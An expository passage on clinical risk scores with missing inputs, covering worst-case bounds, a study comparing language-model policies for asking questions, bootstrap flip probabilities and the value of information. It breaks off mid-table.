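The HEART score, for example, sorts people with chest pain by their risk of a serious heart problem. It gives 0 to 2 points for each of five items: the patient's history, electrocardiogram (ECG), age, risk factors and level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate risk, and 7 or more high risk. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, considers a record with no troponin result. If the other items add up to 2 points, the total could be anywhere from 2 to 4, which spans two categories. If they add up to 0, the total is at most 2 and the risk is low whatever the troponin level. The same arithmetic covers every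 other case:

| Points from the other four items | Possible total | Possible risk | Ask for troponin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–2 | Low | No |
| 1 | 1–3 | Low | No |
| 2 | 2–4 | Low or moderate | Yes |
| 3 | 3–5 | Low or moderate | Yes |
| 4 | 4–6 | Moderate | No |
| 5 | 5–7 | Moderate or high | Yes |
| 6 | 6–8 | Moderate or high | Yes |
| 7 or 8 | 7–10 | High | No |

The check doesn't test whether the score's categories are right. A doctor may still want a troponin result for a patient with 0 other points, because a high level can itself be a sign of a heart attack.

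When the known inputs don't settle the answer, some of the unknown ones may still be irrelevant. The Wells score for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, classes an embolism as likely if the total is above 4. Suppose a patient has 1.5 points for a fast heart rate, and two inputs are unknown: whether the doctor thinks an embolism is the most likely diagnosis (3 points) and whether the patient has coughed up blood (1 point). The total could be as low as 1.5 or as high as 5.5, so the category is undecided. But the doctor's judgment is enough to decide it, because the total is at least 4.5 with those 3 points and at most 2.5 without them. The system should therefore not ask whether the patient has coughed up blood.

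Asking one question at a time also helps. If a patient has 1 HEART point and both the ECG and the troponin result are missing, the total could be anywhere from 1 to 5, and both inputs matter. If the ECG turns out normal, the highest possible total falls to 3 and the system no longer needs the troponin result.

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) defines determinable cases in the same way, and finds that most of the language models' errors came from assuming plausible values for the missing items.

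### Unknown is not normal

Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician, tested the algorithm on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, 200 for each of six calculators. Besides HEART and Wells, the calculators were CURB-65 for pneumonia, qSOFA for suspected sepsis, PERC for ruling out pulmonary embolism, and Cockcroft-Gault, which estimates kidney function so that doctors can adjust drug doses. Each input had a 30% chance of being missing, and Zúñiga selected the cases so that half were not determinable. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, turned the facts of each case into a doctor's note, with traps such as unusual units and readings from an earlier visit.

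A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each note and marked every input as present, absent or unknown. It had to copy the words that supported each claim, and if those words did not appear in the note, code changed the input to unknown. A simulated clinician answered questions from the hidden facts. Vera Zúñiga compared five policies:

- **Ask everything** asks about every unknown input.
- **Bounds** follows the algorithm above.
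- **Bounds plus checks** also asks the clinician to confirm doubtful values that could change the category, and puts the most valuable questions first.
- **Missing is normal** treats every missing input as normal. MedCalc-Bench, the standard benchmark for these calculations, uses the same convention.
- **Agent** hands the whole task to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, which reads the note, asks questions, runs the calculator and answers.

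In the results below, an answer is too early if the known facts do not yet determine the category. Under-triage means putting a patient in a lower risk category than the correct one. Abstentions count as errors when calculating accuracy. All columns except the last are for a clinician who answers correctly, although the troponin result was not yet available in 10% of cases.

| Policy | Accuracy | Questions per case | Irrelevant questions | Answered too early | Under-triage | Accuracy with noisy clinician |
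|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask everything | 99.4% | 1.78 | 48.1% | 0% | 0.1% | 87.0% |
| Bounds | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 87.0% |
| Bounds plus checks | 99.7% | 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 87.2% |
| Missing is normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 0% | 40.0% | 8.5% | 88.0% |
| Agent | 99.6% | 0.99 | 9.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 83.5% |

The bounds policy was as accurate as asking everything and needed about half the questions. With perfect reading and truthful answers, the algorithm would guarantee equal accuracy, because the questions it skips cannot change the category. The experiment shows that Haiku read these notes well enough for the result to hold.

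Treating missing facts as normal put about one patient in twelve in too low a category. In a further test with perfect reading and a natural mix of cases, this policy's accuracy fell from 96.4% when 10% of inputs were missing to 82.4% when half were.

The noisy clinician could not answer 10% of questions, gave wrong answers to 5%, and often gave a range instead of a number. Accuracy fell by 12 to 16 percentage points for every policy that relied on questions, mostly because one "don't know" can leave a category open. "Missing is normal" then had the highest accuracy in the table, but only because it rarely asked anything and so rarely had to abstain. When it answered, it was right 89–91% of the time, compared with about 97% for the other three policies that let code decide, and it under-triaged 8.4% of patients. Ranking policies by an accuracy figure that counts abstentions and wrong answers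 as equally bad can therefore put the most dangerous policy first.

A system that cannot get an answer can also fall back on the highest-risk category still possible. With the noisy clinician, this fallback put 10–13% of patients in too high a category under the bounds policies. Vera Zúñiga calls this the safe direction, which is reasonable if a missed emergency is much worse than an unnecessary admission. If the two errors are closer in severity, the fallback could do more harm than good.

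Vera Zúñiga also applied the check to 584 published case reports from MedCalc-Bench. Only 52% contained enough information to determine the category. The share was 90% for PERC, which a patient fails by failing any one of its eight criteria, but 19% for Wells and 13% for HEART. Treating missing facts as normal gave the correct category for 69% of all reports and 22% of those that used HEART. These last two figures are hard to interpret because the benchmark's labels also treat missing facts as normal and Haiku made more reading errors on real reports. Those errors also affected the bounds, which excluded the true category in 7% of reports.

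### Letting code decide

In the bounds policy, the language model only reads the note. Code adds up the points, chooses the questions and makes the recommendation. The same inputs therefore always lead to the same advice, and an auditor can check the decision rule without studying the model.

This design also makes some reading errors less harmful. Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, overlooked 17% of the findings that the notes ruled out, but it marked them as unknown, so the system asked about them. With Qwen, the system asked 1.23 questions per case, compared with 0.92 with Haiku, and reached 99.8% accuracy, the same as it would with perfect reading. About once in 45 cases, Haiku made the opposite error and marked a finding as absent when the note did not cover it. These errors explain most of Haiku's lost accuracy, because the system doesn't ask about findings marked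 as absent. A model reading notes for such a system should therefore mark a finding as unknown when in doubt.

Code can combine confidence scores with the bounds and ask for confirmation only when a value is both doubtful and able to change the category. With Haiku, treating confidence below 0.95 as doubtful caught 9 errors and added very few questions. Raising the cut-off to 0.99 caught 19 errors but nearly doubled the total number of questions, from 0.90 to 1.71 per case.

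The agent was right on 99.8% of 559 messy notes full of typos, abbreviations and copied text, compared with 98.6% for the bounds policy with Haiku. Vera Zúñiga did not test the bounds policy with Opus as the reader, so the agent may have done better because Opus reads messy notes better than Haiku. That would be a reason to use a stronger reader and still let code decide. With the noisy clinician, the agent answered too early in 2.7% of cases, and the bounds policy never did. Vera Zúñiga does not claim that the bounds policy is more accurate than a capable agent. The main reasons to prefer it are that the agent sometimes answers too early or asks irrelevant questions, and that the policy is easier to audit.

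The experiment has limits. The synthetic notes were cleaner and more complete than real ones, and the clinician was simulated. Models from the same company wrote and read the notes, and a small comparison with notes written by Qwen suggested that this raised Haiku's accuracy by about 3 percentage points. One author designed the study, interpreted the scoring rules and chose how common each finding would be.

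The method also needs an explicit scoring rule, which most advice does not have. Sometimes a rule exists in ordinary language and a model can translate it. In *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o turn the eligibility rules for 82 public benefits in New York City into code. The code runs until it needs a missing fact, which a language model then asks the user for. This approach scored 55.6 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100, while GPT-4o scored 35.7 when it reasoned in words and asked almost the same number of questions. Models working without code often stopped asking before they had all the relevant facts.

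This is a weaker test than the bounds algorithm. The code prompts for whichever fact it reaches next, even if a later step would settle the case using a fact it already has. A mistake in translating a rule would also affect every user the rule applies to.

### When the bounds are too wide

Bounds widen as more facts go missing. When 10% of inputs were missing, 25% of Vera Zúñiga's cases were not determinable. When half the inputs were missing, 82% were not determinable, and the bounds policy saved 34% of the questions instead of 49%.

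A single missing input can change the answer if its range is wide. For men, the Cockcroft-Gault estimate of kidney function is (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine), where creatinine is a waste product in the blood. Suppose a 60-year-old man has a creatinine level of 1.3 mg/dL and no recorded weight. Vera Zúñiga's simulated patients could weigh from 35 to 180 kg, which would put his estimate anywhere from 29.9 to 154 mL/min. The categories change at 30 and 60, so all three remain possible, although the lowest requires a weight of about 35 kg, and hardly any 60-year-old man weighs that little.

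Worst-case bounds on an average are informative only if the missing values themselves have limits, as Molinari (2020) shows in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*. For example, if one missing hospital bill could be for any amount, the average bill has no upper bound. The median has informative bounds whenever more than half the values are known, so a recommendation that can use the median is less sensitive to missing data.

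The risk figures behind a recommendation can have the same problem. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe how to bound a rate when some outcomes are missing. The lower bound is the rate if nobody in the missing group had the outcome, and the upper bound is the rate if everybody did. The gap between them equals the share of missing data. If researchers follow up 70% of patients and find that 10% of those patients had a complication, the rate among all patients is between 7% and 37%. Recruiting more patients would not narrow this range if 30% still dropped out. Dominitz and Manski report that response rates in US election polls are commonly below 2%, and at such rates the range would cover more than 98 percentage points.

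Worst-case bounds are just as wide when researchers compare two treatments, because each patient's outcome under the other treatment is always missing. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the bounds on a treatment's average effect often include zero, in which case they cannot show whether the treatment helps. The same book reports that the statistician William Cochran considered worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often too conservative.

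Assumptions can narrow the bounds, but under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. One way to limit this loss of credibility is to look for the weakest assumption that settles the decision. In the follow-up example, if the recommendation changes at an overall rate of 20%, the rate among the missing patients would have to reach (0.20 − 0.07) / 0.30, or 43%, to change it. That is more than four times the rate among the patients researchers could follow. If doctors can rule out such a large difference, the recommendation is robust, and they don't have to assume the two groups are alike.

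Knowing why a fact is missing can also help. De Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, imagine a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that is never wrong. A patient whose result is missing is 99% likely to be healthy only if positive and negative results are equally likely to go missing. If only positive results go missing, the patient is certainly ill. When nothing is known about the reason, the probability of illness could be anything from 0 to 1. De Cooman and Zaffalon therefore prefer one option to another only if it is better whatever the missing facts turn out to be. They acknowledge that this is too cautious when the reason is known to be harmless, for example when nobody ever records the fact for any patient.

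Two intensive care studies handled missing test results differently. Both used the SOFA score, which rates how badly organs are failing and includes a blood test for bilirubin to assess the liver. *Association of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) components with mortality* treated missing bilirubin results as normal, because doctors usually order the test only when they suspect a liver problem. It excluded patients who were missing any other item. *Acute kidney injury and length of ICU stay in diabetic ketoacidosis* treated every unmeasured item as normal, even though 37% of patients had no bilirubin result and 19% had no platelet count. According to the paper, its scores probably underestimate how ill the patients were.

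### What probabilities add

Sometimes nobody can supply the missing fact and the system still has to give advice. Dominitz and Manski describe two rules for choosing without probabilities. The maximin rule picks the option whose worst result is least bad. The minimax-regret rule compares each option with the best choice for each possible value of the missing fact, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

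These rules give different answers for patient B. Maximin selects treatment because its worst expected loss is 0.95, compared with 1.20 for not treating. Minimax regret selects no treatment because treating is 0.75 worse than not treating if B's risk is 0.05, while not treating is only 0.50 worse than treating if the risk is 0.30.

Neither rule uses the 28% chance that B's risk is the higher value. If that chance were 2%, maximin would still favour treatment, even though treating would have an expected loss of about 0.95, compared with 0.22 for not treating. If it were 70%, B's mean risk would be 0.225, above the decision threshold, but minimax regret would still favour no treatment.

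Bounds also don't account for how often missing facts turn out to be harmless. In Vera Zúñiga's main test, the "missing is normal" approach answered too early in 40% of cases but under-triaged only 8.5% of patients, so roughly four in five of its early answers were right. That is too many errors for an emergency department, but it might be acceptable where mistakes do little harm and asking questions takes a lot of time or effort.

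In *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability* (2014), Chen, Choi and Darwiche measure the chance that a decision would stay the same once the missing facts were known. In one example, two sensors give positive readings, but either could be faulty. Five of the nine combinations of working and faulty sensors would reverse the decision, but they are so unlikely that the decision has a 97.5% chance of staying the same.

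In another example, two weak sensors suggest that someone has broken into a computer network, and two stronger ones have not yet been read. The probability of a break-in is 0.60 and the threshold for acting is 0.55. The decision has only a 53% chance of staying the same after the other two sensors are read. The bounds algorithm would class both examples as not determinable, although the first decision is nearly settled and the second is almost as likely to change as not. The algorithm would still be useful in the second example, because it would show that only one of the two unread sensors can change the decision.

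The distance between a probability and the threshold is a poor substitute for this calculation. With a threshold of 0.5, Chen and colleagues give one case in which the probability is 0.775 and the decision has a 78% chance of staying the same, and another in which the probability is only 0.599 but the missing readings are too weak to change the decision.

These calculations can be slow because the number of completions doubles with each unknown yes-or-no fact. They also require a probability for every completion, and Dominitz and Manski argue that researchers often have no credible basis for choosing these probabilities. A system can reduce both problems by checking the bounds first and estimating the chance of a flip only when the bounds don't determine the answer.

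## Estimating the chance that the recommendation would flip

The example assumed a 28% chance that Patient B's risk is above the decision threshold, but a real system has to estimate that chance. When the risk comes from a statistical model, the usual approach is to find out how much it would vary if researchers had built the model from other patients' data.

### Counting flips across refitted models

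A prediction model estimates a person's risk from facts such as age and blood pressure. Researchers fit the model to the records of one group of patients. Another group of the same size from the same population would have produced a somewhat different model, and so somewhat different risk estimates. Researchers rarely have a second group, so they imitate one with the bootstrap, which draws a new sample at random from the records they already have. Each record goes back into the pool after it is drawn, so the new sample contains some patients several times and others not at all.

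Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, describe how to get a flip probability this way:

1. Calculate each person's risk with the original model and note which side of the threshold it falls on.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the same size as the original dataset.
3. Build a new model on that sample, repeating every step that went into the original.
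4. Use the new model to calculate the risk of each person in the original dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 new models.
6. For each person, count the share of new models that put the risk on the other side of the threshold.

They call this share the classification instability index. If 280 of 1,000 new models gave patient B a risk above 0.20, B's index would be 0.28.

Step 3 can be difficult because researchers make some modelling choices by hand. If they keep those choices fixed in every new model, the index leaves out the uncertainty those choices add. The type of model also affects how much the predictions vary. Riley and Collins built random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, from the records of 752 heart attack patients. With the software's default settings, someone whose original predicted risk was 0.1 could get a prediction anywhere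 from 0 to 0.5 from the new forests. Limiting each tree to three levels made the forest about as stable as a regression model built on the same records.

A Bayesian model makes refitting unnecessary. It produces a posterior distribution, which shows how probable each value of the risk is given the data and some starting assumptions. The flip probability is the share of that distribution beyond the threshold. Riley and colleagues describe a Bayesian model of cancer patients' risk of needing acute care after starting chemotherapy. Its developers used a threshold of 0.2 and suggested getting more information about every patient whose uncertainty interval included that value. This test is cruder than a flip probability, because a 95% interval can include the threshold whether 3% or 49% of the distribution lies beyond it.

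The index estimates how often another dataset would have led to different advice, while the posterior gives the probability that the person's risk is on the other side of the decision threshold. Only the posterior gives a flip probability in the strict sense, and even that depends on what "the person's risk" means. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) points out that a risk is always the frequency of an event in some group of similar people, and that everyone belongs to countless groups. For a similar reason, Riley and Collins call the range of risks from the new models a "stability interval", because "confidence interval" would suggest that it probably contains a true value.

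### How much data it takes

In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) calculated the index for two models of the risk of death after a heart attack, using a threshold of 0.1. For the model built on 40,830 patients, the index was small except for people very close to the threshold. For the model built on 500 patients, some people with an original risk of 0.2 had a 15–20% chance of falling below the threshold.

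The c-statistic, a standard measure of accuracy, did not show this. It is the proportion of pairs of patients, one who died and one who survived, in which the model gave the higher risk to the one who died. It was 0.80 for the large model and 0.82 for the small one. It also stayed between 0.77 and 0.82 in 95% of the small model's refits, because it averages over all patients and individual errors largely cancel out.

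Researchers can also estimate flip probabilities before they build a model. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, did this for a model of acute kidney injury in intensive care. They assumed that doctors would monitor a patient more closely if the risk of injury within 48 hours was above 10%. They compared the 20,413 patient records they had with 511, the minimum that earlier sample-size rules recommend for a model with nine predictors.

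| | 20,413 patients | 511 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average width of a patient's 95% interval | 0.027 | 0.17 |
| Average flip probability | 2.2% | 13% |
| Median flip probability | 0% | 6% |
| Highest flip probability | 50% | 50% |

With the smaller dataset, about one recommendation in eight would be on the wrong side of the threshold, compared with one in 45 with the larger one. The highest chance of a flip is 50% for both because a patient whose risk is almost exactly 10% is about equally likely to land on either side, however many records there are.

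These figures come from a formula and depend on an assumed model. Earlier studies had reported their models poorly, so Riley and colleagues gave all nine predictors equal weight and treated the resulting risks as true. They call this a potentially strong assumption. The table is therefore better evidence about the effect of sample size than about any real patient's flip probability.

The formula uses the log odds of a risk p, ln(p/(1 − p)). In a logistic regression, the error in a person's estimated log odds roughly follows a normal distribution, and the standard error of the estimate halves when the number of patients quadruples. The flip probability is found by dividing the distance between the risk and the threshold, both in log odds, by the standard error and looking up the result in a table of the normal distribution.

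The same paper has an example about foot ulcers in people with diabetes. One group has a risk of about 13%, or −1.86 in log odds, and the suggested threshold for preventive treatment is 6%, or −2.75. With 453 participants, the standard error for this group is about 0.53, so the threshold is 1.7 standard errors away and the flip probability is about 5%. If the treatment were so expensive or unpleasant that the threshold rose to 20%, the distance would shrink to 0.9 standard errors and the flip probability would rise to about 18%. Lowering that to about 7% would take 1,224 participants. A flip probability therefore applies to one decision, and moving the threshold changes it even if the model and the patient stay the same.

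An average can also hide differences between groups. In the kidney example, 72% of patients were White and 2% were Asian. When Riley and colleagues added ethnicity to the assumed model and set the sample size at 795, the average flip probability was 11% overall, but 10% for White patients and 19% for Asian patients. A second part of the paper (December 2025) extends the method to events that can happen at any time during follow-up, such as a cancer returning.

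### Why the mean decides

If the system has to advise now, it should still base its recommendation on the mean risk, even when the flip probability is high. Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023) defend this view in *Decision curve analysis* with the example of a statistician who has to catch a train. One bus gets to the station on time 70% of the time and the other 67%, but the data are too few for the difference to be statistically significant. The statistician should still take the first bus, because the only alternative to using the estimates is to toss a coin.

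The flip probability can exceed 50% when the recommendation is right. Suppose another patient has the same costs and threshold as B, but has a 60% chance of a risk of 0.22 and a 40% chance of a risk of 0.05. The mean risk is 0.152, below the threshold of 0.20, so the system should advise against treatment even though treatment is probably better. If the risk is 0.22, not treating costs only 0.10 more than treating. If it is 0.05, treating costs 0.75 more than not treating. The flip probability ignores this difference in size, which the mean takes into account.

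Vickers and colleagues also argue that waiting for certainty does harm. They imagine a model, tested on 600 men, that helps decide who should have a prostate biopsy. At a threshold of 10%, it would spare 9 in every 100 men a biopsy without missing too many serious cancers. Its advantage over a biopsy for everyone is not quite statistically significant, and a reliable test would need four or five times as many men. At a threshold of 5%, even 250,000 would be too few. Doctors who insisted on significance would keep doing unnecessary biopsies in the meantime. The example concerns adopting a model, but the reasoning also applies to a single patient who needs a decision today.

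A separate argument is that patients should not see this uncertainty at all. In their 2021 textbook *Medical Risk Prediction Models*, Gerds and Kattan consider confidence intervals around predicted risks of limited use, mainly because the intervals are hard to interpret, though they note that many clinicians and statisticians "adamantly demand" them. Riley and colleagues, who cite Kattan among the opponents in their article on uncertain risk estimates, explain the difficulty. Even a single risk figure leaves patients unsure what will happen to them. An interval adds doubt about the figure itself, which may confuse or worry them without changing what they should do.

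### What the flip probability is for

Riley and colleagues accept that a single risk figure can guide the decision, and they don't want doctors to give every patient an interval by default. They argue for calculating the uncertainty because it helps with other choices. If 60% of the distribution of a patient's estimated risk is below the threshold and 40% is above, a doctor may want another test before acting. If the model is very uncertain about patients like this one, the doctor and patient may ignore the model and rely on other evidence. Regulators and guideline writers can use the same information to decide whether to endorse the model.

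Vickers and colleagues agree with much of this. They write that people want to know which decision to make and how confident to be in it, and that low confidence is a reason for more research. In their example, the statistician takes the faster bus but might collect more journey times before the next trip. One measure they suggest is the probability that using the model is the best strategy. There is little doubt when this probability is near 1, and much more as it falls toward 0.5. Subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that the choice of strategy would flip.

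The two sides therefore disagree more about who should see the result than about the calculation. The flip probability matters when the doctor can still order a test, wait or consult someone else. Whether a test is worthwhile also depends on its price and on how harmful a wrong choice would be.

### A biopsy decision that flips

Calculating the uncertainty can also change the mean. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 0.05. That threshold implies he considers a missed cancer 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy. The fitted logistic regression gives him a risk of 0.051, but its bootstrap versions give a skewed distribution of risks with a mean of 0.047 and a median of 0.043.

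| Estimate | Risk | Expected cost of biopsy | Expected cost of no biopsy | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | 0.051 | 0.949 | 0.969 | Biopsy |
| Mean of the distribution | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.893 | No biopsy |
| Median of the distribution | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0.817 | No biopsy |

Riley and colleagues recommend using the mean, so the advice changes to no biopsy. This follows from the rule that only the mean counts, because a fitted model's output is an estimate from one set of coefficients and may differ from the average over all the plausible ones. Someone who accepts the rule therefore has a reason to calculate the distribution even if no patient sees it. The median is also below 0.05, so more than half of the new models put this man below the threshold. His classification instability index is therefore above 50%, which means that most of the new models give different advice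 from the original.

However, the case for 0.047 is weaker than it looks. It depends on treating the new models' estimates as a sample of plausible risks for this man. Statisticians also use the bootstrap to detect bias, and used that way, the same numbers suggest a higher risk. If models built from copies of the data give estimates 0.004 lower on average than the original model, the original estimate may be too low by the same amount. Correcting for that would raise his estimated risk to 0.055, and the recommendation would again be a biopsy.

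Having the biopsy and not having it are almost equally good choices here. At a risk of 0.047, having the biopsy would be worse by 0.06, where 1 is the harm of a needless biopsy. At 0.051, it would be better by 0.02. Riley and colleagues note that switches like this are most likely when the estimate is close to the threshold and the distribution is heavily skewed. A system should describe such a case as a near-tie and let the man decide based on how he feels about biopsies.

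### If the decision maker dislikes ambiguity

So far the decision maker has cared only about expected cost. Many people also dislike not knowing the probabilities, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. In the economist Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment, people would rather bet on an urn known to hold 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they bet on. For someone with this preference, the spread of possible risks affects the decision.

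One simple way to model it is to mix the expected cost with the worst case:

cost used for the decision = (1 − w) × expected cost + w × worst-case cost

The weight w is 0 for someone who cares only about the expected cost and 1 for someone who looks only at the worst case. For patient B, treating has an expected cost of 0.88 and a worst case of 0.95. Not treating has an expected cost of 0.48 and a worst case of 1.20. The two options tie when w is 0.40/0.65, or about 0.62. Above that weight, the recommendation for B flips from not treating to treating, so it also depends on the decision maker's attitude to ambiguity.

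A patient whose risk is known to be exactly 0.12 has the same expected costs as B but no worse case to consider, so no value of w would change the advice. Someone who minimises expected cost makes the same decision for both patients, while someone sufficiently averse to ambiguity treats only B.

Ambiguity aversion favours the option whose expected harm depends less on the unknown risk. For B that is treatment, because a missed disease is four times as bad as a needless treatment. If the treatment were dangerous and the disease mild, ambiguity aversion would favour withholding treatment.

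Riley and colleagues give an example in which a model estimates a man's risk of prostate cancer at 0.005, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.10. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might see no need for a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old might worry about the 0.10 and ask for more information. Expected cost can explain this difference without ambiguity aversion, although the example resembles worst-case reasoning. The younger man has more to gain from early detection, so his decision threshold is lower, and asking for information before a serious decision can make sense for someone who cares only about expected cost.

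The worst case also depends on factors unrelated to the patient. A 99% interval has a more extreme upper end than a 95% interval, and a model built on 500 records usually has a wider interval than one built on 40,000. Under a strict worst-case rule, a patient could get a biopsy because the model was built on too few records. A system that serves many people also lacks information about how each of them feels about ambiguity. It can base its recommendation on the mean and report the flip probability separately, so that people who care about the spread can consider it.

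### What the index leaves out

The bootstrap measures only the error that comes from which patients happened to end up in the dataset. If a laboratory's equipment read 10% too high throughout a study, every bootstrap sample would contain the same mistake. The new models would agree with one another and the index would be low, but their predicted risks could still be wrong. Riley and Collins also warn that the bootstrap only covers the population the data came from. A model built in one hospital may have a low index there and give poor advice in another.

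The index also treats the type of model as fixed. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) built five types of model from the same records of 6,087 patients with leg symptoms, 19% of whom had a deep vein thrombosis. All five used the same six facts about each patient and had similar c-statistics. The researchers used a low threshold of 2% because a missed clot can be fatal.

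| Type of model | c-statistic | Risk for patient 195 | Clots above the threshold | Clot-free patients below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 1.1% | 98% | 31% |
| Ridge regression | 0.84 | 2.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network | 0.84 | 1.2% | 82% | 75% |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 0% | 81% | 81% |
| Support vector machine | 0.82 | 10% | 100% | 0% |

Two models put patient 195 above the threshold, and the other three put the patient below it. Some of the disagreement arose because the random forest and the support vector machine were poorly calibrated, which is a reason to fix or reject them. But the neural network would have missed 18% of the clots and logistic regression 2%, even though both were well calibrated and had the same c-statistic. Large disagreements don't always change the recommendation. The random forest estimated another patient's risk at 3% and the neural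 network estimated it at 37%, but all five models put that patient above the threshold.

Barreñada and colleagues measured how much these omissions matter. They built models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous, with a threshold of 10% for referral to a specialist surgeon. They combined 33 ways of building the model, 6 ways of defining or filling in the data and 3 hospitals as the source of patients. They trained each of the 594 combinations on 100 random samples, which made 59,400 models for each sample size, and applied them all to the same 100 patients. For each patient, they counted the share of models that disagreed with the majority:

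| Patients used to train each model | Only the sample varies | Method, data and hospital vary too |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 6% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 11% |

More data almost eliminated the disagreement that a bootstrap can detect, but hardly reduced the remaining disagreement. With 10,000 training patients, the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks still spanned 0.39 on average, and 0.99 for one patient. The average c-statistic was 0.92 to 0.93 throughout.

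The 11% is not the chance that the recommendation would flip for any particular patient. It weights all 594 combinations equally, although a good statistician would consider some much more sensible than others, and a different list of combinations would have produced a different figure. The larger training sets were also synthetic, generated from real patients' records. But Barreñada and colleagues used the same six predictors in every model, and they think their study probably understates the full uncertainty.

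They don't conclude that doctors should stop using such models. A model can improve results across all patients even if an equally good model would have advised some of them differently. But a flip probability of 1% from a bootstrap should come with a statement of what it covers, such as "if we had built the same kind of model from other patients at this hospital".

Finding the remaining errors requires comparing the predictions with what happened to new patients. Riley and colleagues show such a comparison for a model of breast cancer recurrence. Among women whose predicted risk was 0.2, the actual risk in the new data was probably between 0.25 and 0.45. If the threshold for extra treatment were 0.22, the model would probably have given all these women the wrong advice. Refitting the model on its original data could not have revealed the problem.

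## Calculating what more information would be worth

Checking a model against new patients can take months, and even one extra question takes up a patient's time. The value of information shows whether either is worth doing, because it includes how much better the new choice would be, which a flip probability leaves out.

### Perfect, partial and sample information

Let C(d, θ) be the cost of option d when the unknown facts have the values θ, and let E stand for an average over everything still unknown. Someone who must choose now picks the option with the lowest average cost:

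Expected cost now = lowest E[C(d, θ)] over all options d

Three standard measures compare this with the expected cost of choosing later. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) assumes that the decision maker first learns everything relevant:

EVPI = expected cost now − E[lowest C(d, θ)]

The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) assumes that they learn the exact value of one input, x, and nothing else:

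EVPPI = expected cost now − E[lowest E[C(d, θ) given x]]

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) assumes that they get some imperfect evidence, y, such as a test result or a study of a certain size:

EVSI = expected cost now − E[lowest E[C(d, θ) given y]]

None of these can be negative, because the decision maker can ignore what they learn. The EVPI is an upper limit on the other two, so a test that costs more than the EVPI is never worth doing.

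For patient B, not treating is the best option and has an expected harm of 0.48, where 1 is the harm of a needless treatment. Suppose the doctor can first ask whether one of B's parents had the disease. The answer has a 72% chance of putting B's risk at 0.05, in which case not treating has an expected harm of 0.20. It has a 28% chance of putting the risk at 0.30, in which case treating has an expected harm of 0.70. The expected harm if the doctor asks first is 0.72 × 0.20 + 0.28 × 0.70, or 0.34. The answer is therefore worth 0.48 − 0.34, or 0.14.

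Among 1,000 patients like B, asking the question would lead doctors to treat the 280 at higher risk. Treating the 84 who are ill avoids a loss of 336, while needlessly treating the 196 who are healthy adds a loss of 196. The net gain is 140, or 0.14 per patient.

Learning whether B is actually ill would be worth more. The right choice costs nothing, so the EVPI is the full 0.48.

B may also be wrong about a parent's medical history. If B is right 90% of the time, a "yes" raises B's mean risk to 0.24, so the doctor should treat, but the answer is worth only 0.072, about half as much as a reliable one. If B is right less than about 79% of the time, the answer is worth nothing, because even a "yes" leaves the mean risk below the decision threshold of 0.20.

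### Patient C

Patient C's risk is equally likely to be 0.18 or 0.21. The mean is 0.195, just below the threshold, so the system recommends not treating C. The table shows what learning the family history would be worth for each patient.

| Patient | Possible risks | Expected cost now | Expected cost after learning the risk | Value of the answer | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 or 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0% |
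| B | 0.05 or 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 28% |
| C | 0.18 or 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.755 | 0.025 | 50% |

C has the highest flip probability, but learning the patient's family history is worth more than five times as much for B. With two options, the value of the information is the flip probability multiplied by the average loss from keeping the old recommendation when the other option is better. This is 0.28 × 0.50 = 0.14 for B and 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025 for C. If C's risk turns out to be 0.21, treating is only slightly better. A clinic with time to look into one patient's family history should therefore choose B.

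### Withhold, test or treat

The same calculation produces the two thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer introduced in 1980. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* defines the testing threshold as the point where a doctor is indifferent between ruling out the disease and testing for it, and the test-treatment threshold as the point where the doctor is indifferent between testing and starting treatment immediately.

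Suppose a test detects 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). Its price, discomfort and delay add up to a cost of 0.2. If the doctor treats only patients who test positive, then for a patient with risk p:

Expected cost of testing = cost of the test + p × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of untreated disease + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × cost of needless treatment

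With these numbers, the expected cost is 0.3 + 0.3p. Setting it equal to the cost of not treating, 4p, gives a testing threshold of 0.08. Setting it equal to the cost of treating, 1 − p, gives a test-treatment threshold of 0.54. This divides patients into three zones:

| Risk of disease | Best option | Patients in this zone |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.08 | Withhold treatment | None |
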